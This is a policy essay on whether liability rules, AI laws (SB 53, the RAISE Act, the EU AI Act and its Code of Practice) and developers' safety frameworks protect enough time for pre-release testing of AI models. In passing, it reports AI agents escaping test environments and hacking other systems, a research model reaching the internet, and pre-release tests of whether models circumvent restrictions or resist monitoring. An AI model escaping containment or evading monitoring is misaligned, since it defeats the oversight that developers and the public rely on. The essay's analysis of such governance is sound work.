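The rules on evidence should help people injured by complicated products. A person with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

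These rules would make a case like the Raines' easier to bring in Europe, since the directive covers death and medically recognised psychological harm. A company whose servers an AI agent attacked couldn't claim compensation under it, because only individuals can claim. The directive doesn't specify how long a firm must test. In theory, a developer could have rushed a model out before 9 December to avoid the new rules, but a later substantial modification would bring the model under them.

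### Where liability falls short

Liability works poorly for harms larger than the firm can pay. A 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster is an expected loss of $100 million. A firm worth $50 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $5 million. In the earlier testing model, a firm with only that much at stake wouldn't test at all.

Compulsory insurance is the usual answer. American nuclear operators must carry $500 million of insurance per site and contribute to a shared fund, and together these would cover about $16 billion. An insurer could also charge a developer more for shortening its tests, so the developer would pay before release instead of after an accident. But insurers have little data to price an AI disaster and, as Anthropic has warned, might be unable to cover one.

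In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) also suggests that courts award extra punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. If a developer causes a thousand $10 million accidents for every $1 trillion disaster, it would need to pay an extra $1 billion for each accident. Current law makes this difficult because the Supreme Court has said that punitive awards more than nine times the compensation, or about $90 million in this example, will rarely be constitutional.

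When a harm costs many people a small amount each, hardly anyone sues. If a flawed model costs a million people $30 each, the total loss is $30 million, but it makes no sense for any one of them to hire a lawyer over $30. Class actions and lawsuits by states can combine these losses, but only if somebody notices them and can trace them to the model.

Delay weakens the threat of liability further. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and more than two and a half years later the families' cases were still in their early stages. In the earlier model, making the firm pay for all the harm moved its best release date from day 32 to day 46. If the firm expects to pay five years later, discounts future costs by 10% a year and gives victims an even chance of winning, its best release date is about day 38. The manager who chose the date may also have left by the time the firm pays. Boeing paid for the 737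 MAX crashes years after the decisions that led to them.

Liability can also discourage a firm from looking for problems. Ford's crash tests helped the plaintiffs win, and the Raines built part of their case on scores that OpenAI published about its own model. A cautious lawyer might advise a company to run fewer tests or to avoid writing down the results. *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) shows that firms may investigate less if they have to reveal whatever they find. In the paper's model, this happens when firms face no liability or are liable only for negligence. It doesn't happen under strict liability, because the firm pays for the harm whether or not it knew about the danger, so it gains nothing by staying ignorant.

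Courts can already punish a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but they can't recover the results of tests it never ran. A duty to run specified tests and keep the results would give courts more of this evidence. It would also help careful developers show a jury what they tested, what they fixed and why they thought the model was ready. Developers might still choose easy tests, so someone else would need to decide which tests are required.

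## Do AI laws and company policies protect time for testing?

A law could protect testing time by requiring tests before release, setting a minimum number of days for them, making developers disclose how long testing took, or letting someone delay a launch. No AI law in force sets a minimum number of days. The closest thing is a figure of 20 business days in a voluntary European code of practice.

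### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk, and they must "write, implement, comply with" it, according to the text quoted in METR's comparison of company policies.

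SB 53 therefore turns some of a company's own promises into legal duties, but the company chooses what to promise. The state can sue a company that promises 20 days of testing and stops after 10, but it has very little to enforce if the company promises only "appropriate" testing. A cautious lawyer would recommend the vaguer promise. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it could cut a promised testing period and release the model before explaining why.

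California also requires developers to publish a report on each new model. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the report is due by the time the model is released and must include the release date. It doesn't have to include the date testers received the model. California could make testing time public by adding one line to the law to require that date.

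The maximum penalty is small, at $1 million according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. Anthropic took in about that much every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. In the earlier model of testing time, a firm with 14 days left for testing keeps its promised date if missing it would cost more than $11.5 million. If the firm were certain to be fined $1 million for releasing on that date, that threshold would rise only to $12.5 million.

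Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that a company's framework under SB 53 must also assess catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models, which a rule about launches would miss.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the law close to SB 53. The maximum fine is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The prohibition was the part most likely to have delayed a launch, because it would have applied regardless of the date the developer had announced.

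### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make them misbehave, and to reduce the risks they find. The Act doesn't specify how long this should take. The safety chapter of the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more detailed. Signing is voluntary, but following the code is a recognised way to show compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

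Signatories agree to release a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable. They also agree to give evaluation teams enough time to design, run and analyse their tests, and an appendix suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. In the earlier example of a late model, where testers get the finished model on day 50, 20 business days would extend testing to about day 78 instead of day 60.

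METR had 10 business days to test Claude Opus 5.5, half the time suggested in the code. This doesn't show that Anthropic broke the code, since METR's work was only one part of the evaluation and other teams may have had longer. The suggested time is also guidance, so a developer could argue that a particular test needs less.

Signatories must send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time they release it. If they are acting in good faith and send an interim report first, they can send the full one up to 15 business days later. The office might therefore receive the full account of the testing three weeks after the model's release.

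Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, make developers restrict or withdraw them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent is about 11 days' revenue, a far more serious threat than California's. But developers don't need the Commission's approval to launch a model, so it will usually act after the launch.

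The Commission had announced no fines under these powers by early December. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Those cases concern the security of the companies' testing rather than its length.

### Federal proposals and the White House accord

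No US federal law requires private AI developers to test a model before releasing it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would prohibit developers from releasing an advanced system unless they took part in a government testing programme. Violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day, which could soon exceed the cost of missing a release date, but Congress hasn't passed the bill.

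Anthropic circulated a weaker draft in Congress in 2026. According to The Next Web, the draft would let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under a rule like that, a short evaluation could help the developer by leaving the government with less evidence to show the court.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed five broader principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from completely taking over its own development, and a slower pace at the frontier. Embedded evaluators are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They could start work months before a launch and would notice if the company shortened its tests, but access alone wouldn't let them delay anything.

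On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An auditor could check whether a company had kept to its testing schedule only if the company had written one down. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

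| Measure | Status | Tests before release | Minimum time | Public disclosure of testing time | Who can delay a launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Law | As the developer's own framework promises | None | No | The developer |
| RAISE Act | Law from January 2027 | As the developer's own framework promises | None | No | The developer |
| EU AI Act | Law | Required for the most capable models | None | No | The developer; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
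| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Required of signatories | Suggests 20 business days | No | The developer |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Proposed | Required | None | No | The federal government |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Controls and audits | None reported | None reported | The developer |

### What the developers promise

Twelve companies had published safety policies when METR compared them in December 2025. Nine of the policies covered when or how often to test, and nine gave conditions for halting a release. The clauses on when to test mostly tie testing to events, such as a new model or a large gain in capability, rather than to a number of days.

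Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group can decide that no further action is necessary if a model's automated test scores stay below levels the company set in advance. The group can also ask for deeper tests or more evidence that the safeguards work, which is the main way the policy could lengthen testing. But OpenAI tells the group to try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

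If a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, the framework lets OpenAI lower its own requirements, but only after it has rigorously confirmed what the rival did and concluded that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

This clause covers safeguards and doesn't let OpenAI skip its tests, but it could still save time. If OpenAI dropped a filter that would have taken a week to build and a week to test, the model could be ready two weeks earlier. However, somebody has to examine the rival's model properly before OpenAI can use the clause, so it is a poor justification for rushing out a release the following week.

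OpenAI's more recent paper, *Managing frontier AI risk*, adds reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and before it moves from staff use to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the paper, describes the checks at each point. Before staff can use a model outside its sealed research environment, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around restrictions and how easy it is to monitor. Some of these tests replay records of real programming work. Before public release, the company runs more evaluations, arranges outside tests for its most capable models, and looks again at any alarms the model set off during staff use.

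The period of staff use could be the most useful addition, because people doing ordinary work find problems that a test designer didn't think of. But the news report mentions no minimum length for it, so a model could pass the first review on Monday and the second on Friday, after only a few days of staff use.

Anthropic has weakened its main promise to delay models. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to holding a model back if adequate safeguards weren't ready. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, relies more on regular public risk reports and commits Anthropic to delay only when it is leading the AI race and the risk of catastrophe is significant. Under those terms, a developer that thinks it is slightly behind would have no duty to delay, even though it has the most reason to hurry.

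Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework links release more closely to test results. Under version 3, if a model reaches one of the framework's danger levels, the company makes it generally available only after a governance body accepts the argument that it is safe. That body can take as long as it likes to decide, but it is part of the company that wants to release the model.

### Who can change the policies, and what happens after a breach?

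Each company can rewrite its own policy. At Anthropic, the board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. This process makes a hasty change harder, but it didn't prevent the one in February.

A company's safety policy can be incomplete when the company needs it, as OpenAI's was in 2026. Its 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of any model with critical hacking ability until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. OpenAI hadn't specified them when its model Astra came close to the threshold in August. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company then began rewriting the framework and introduced monitoring that added about 20% to its computing costs. After its tests confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level, OpenAI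 released the model in September with stronger safeguards.

The result changed what OpenAI did, at considerable expense. But the company seems to have worked out its standard for release when the model was already finished or nearly finished. That is a bad time to set a standard, for much the same reason that a team close to a launch is a bad judge of whether a late change needs retesting.

The people who apply a policy can change too. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

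An employee who thinks OpenAI has broken its Preparedness Framework can complain internally, and the company promises to investigate and take "appropriate and proportional corrective action". Outsiders have few ways to enforce the framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to show how it complies with SB 53 and the European code, but it kept the practices that go beyond the law in the Preparedness Framework. Those extra promises are probably harder for a state to enforce, though consumer-protection law might still apply if OpenAI misled customers about them.

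### Pauses and waiting periods

Amodei announced several delays in November, with different effects. The first was a training delay of at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

Starting six weeks late doesn't by itself give testers more time with the finished model. If the release also moves by six weeks, the evaluation window stays the same, and if Anthropic had already promised a release date, the window would shrink. The extra preparation may still make the model safer before testers get it. According to a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Anthropic is also moving many researchers from improving capabilities to safety work, which might help testing more than the delay does.

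As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This is close to annawang's proposal for a minimum wait before internal use. The wait should allow some testing before the model is used to build its successor, if testers get access at the start. The wait doesn't delay public release, and the company could spend those two weeks preparing a launch.

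Only the third measure, the pause on general release of new frontier models until Anthropic's misuse filters improve, directly delays a public launch. The pause has no fixed length and lasts until Anthropic decides the filters are good enough.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but said it didn't go far enough. Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This is a criticism of the delay as a way to slow AI in general, and six weeks could still be plenty of time to fix a particular security problem.

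OpenAI's pauses in 2026 also affected training more than release. In August it stopped some training of an upcoming model for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. From 20 September to 1 October, after a research model reached the internet, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. A pause like that gives testers 11 fewer days unless the company also delays the release.

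### A minimum time, a required result or disclosure?

A minimum testing time is easy to check, and staff can simply cite it when a manager wants to launch tomorrow. The strongest objection is that it wastes time on releases that don't need that much testing. The table uses the earlier model of testing time to give a rough estimate of the effect of a 20-day minimum if each day of delay costs $1 million. Without the minimum, the firm would release a minor update untested and a major model after 14 days of testing.

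| Release | Whose losses count | Cost of the extra delay | Expected loss prevented | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor update | The firm's ($20 million) | $20 million | $12.6 million | −$7.4 million |
| Minor update | Everyone's ($40 million) | $20 million | $25.3 million | +$5.3 million |
| Major model | The firm's ($100 million) | $6 million | $12.9 million | +$6.9 million |
| Major model | Everyone's ($200 million) | $6 million | $25.7 million | +$19.7 million |

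The numbers are invented, but they show why developers and the public might disagree about the rule. A firm that releases 11 minor updates for each major model would lose about $81 million on the updates and gain about $7 million on the model, so it would oppose the rule. If harm to everyone else counts too, the rule is worthwhile for both kinds of release. It would still be wasteful for an update that could cause only $5 million of harm in total, so a sensible minimum would apply only to major changes, and "major" would need a definition.

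A minimum testing period can also discourage developers from fixing flaws. If a developer finds a flaw on day 18 of 20 and fixing it restarts the clock, the fix adds almost three weeks. The rule would need to require a shorter retest for safety fixes, as the contract clause described earlier does.

The second option is to make release depend on test results. Testing can then last as long as the problem requires, and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra shows that this can work even without a law. But people will argue about the threshold, especially when results are unclear, as in the early tests of Astra, which left its risk level uncertain. A company that has already scheduled a launch can usually find a reasonable-sounding argument for the interpretation it prefers.

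The effect of a short evaluation depends on whether a developer may release a model when the results are unclear. A short evaluation helps the developer if release is allowed unless tests show that the model is dangerous, because weak tests find less. It hurts the developer if tests must first show that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic's draft bill allowed release unless tests showed danger. The European code requires acceptable risk but lets the developer decide whether the model meets that standard. Giving that decision to an outside judge would make the requirement much stronger, though there would still be no agreed measure of safety.

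Disclosing testing dates is the easiest option, because it would add only a few lines to each system card and would not delay harmless updates. But nobody may act on the information. By the time the public reads that testers had four days, the model is already out, and customers who like it probably won't stop using it.

Requiring developers to publish the dates before release would give people time to object, but it would also force developers to preannounce their models, much as the FCC's filing rules prompted Apple to announce the first iPhone early. Those announcements could create the deadlines the rule was meant to expose. A confidential report to a regulator two weeks before launch would avoid that problem, provided the regulator had the staff to read it and the power to ask for more time.

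These options would work better together. Disclosure would show whether 20 business days is normal or rare, which lawmakers should know before they make it compulsory. A minimum testing period makes most sense for outside evaluators, who can't insist on more time, and for models with major new abilities. A required test result could then delay a model's release beyond that minimum. Rivals would also face the same rules, so they wouldn't need a private agreement to wait, which might break antitrust law.
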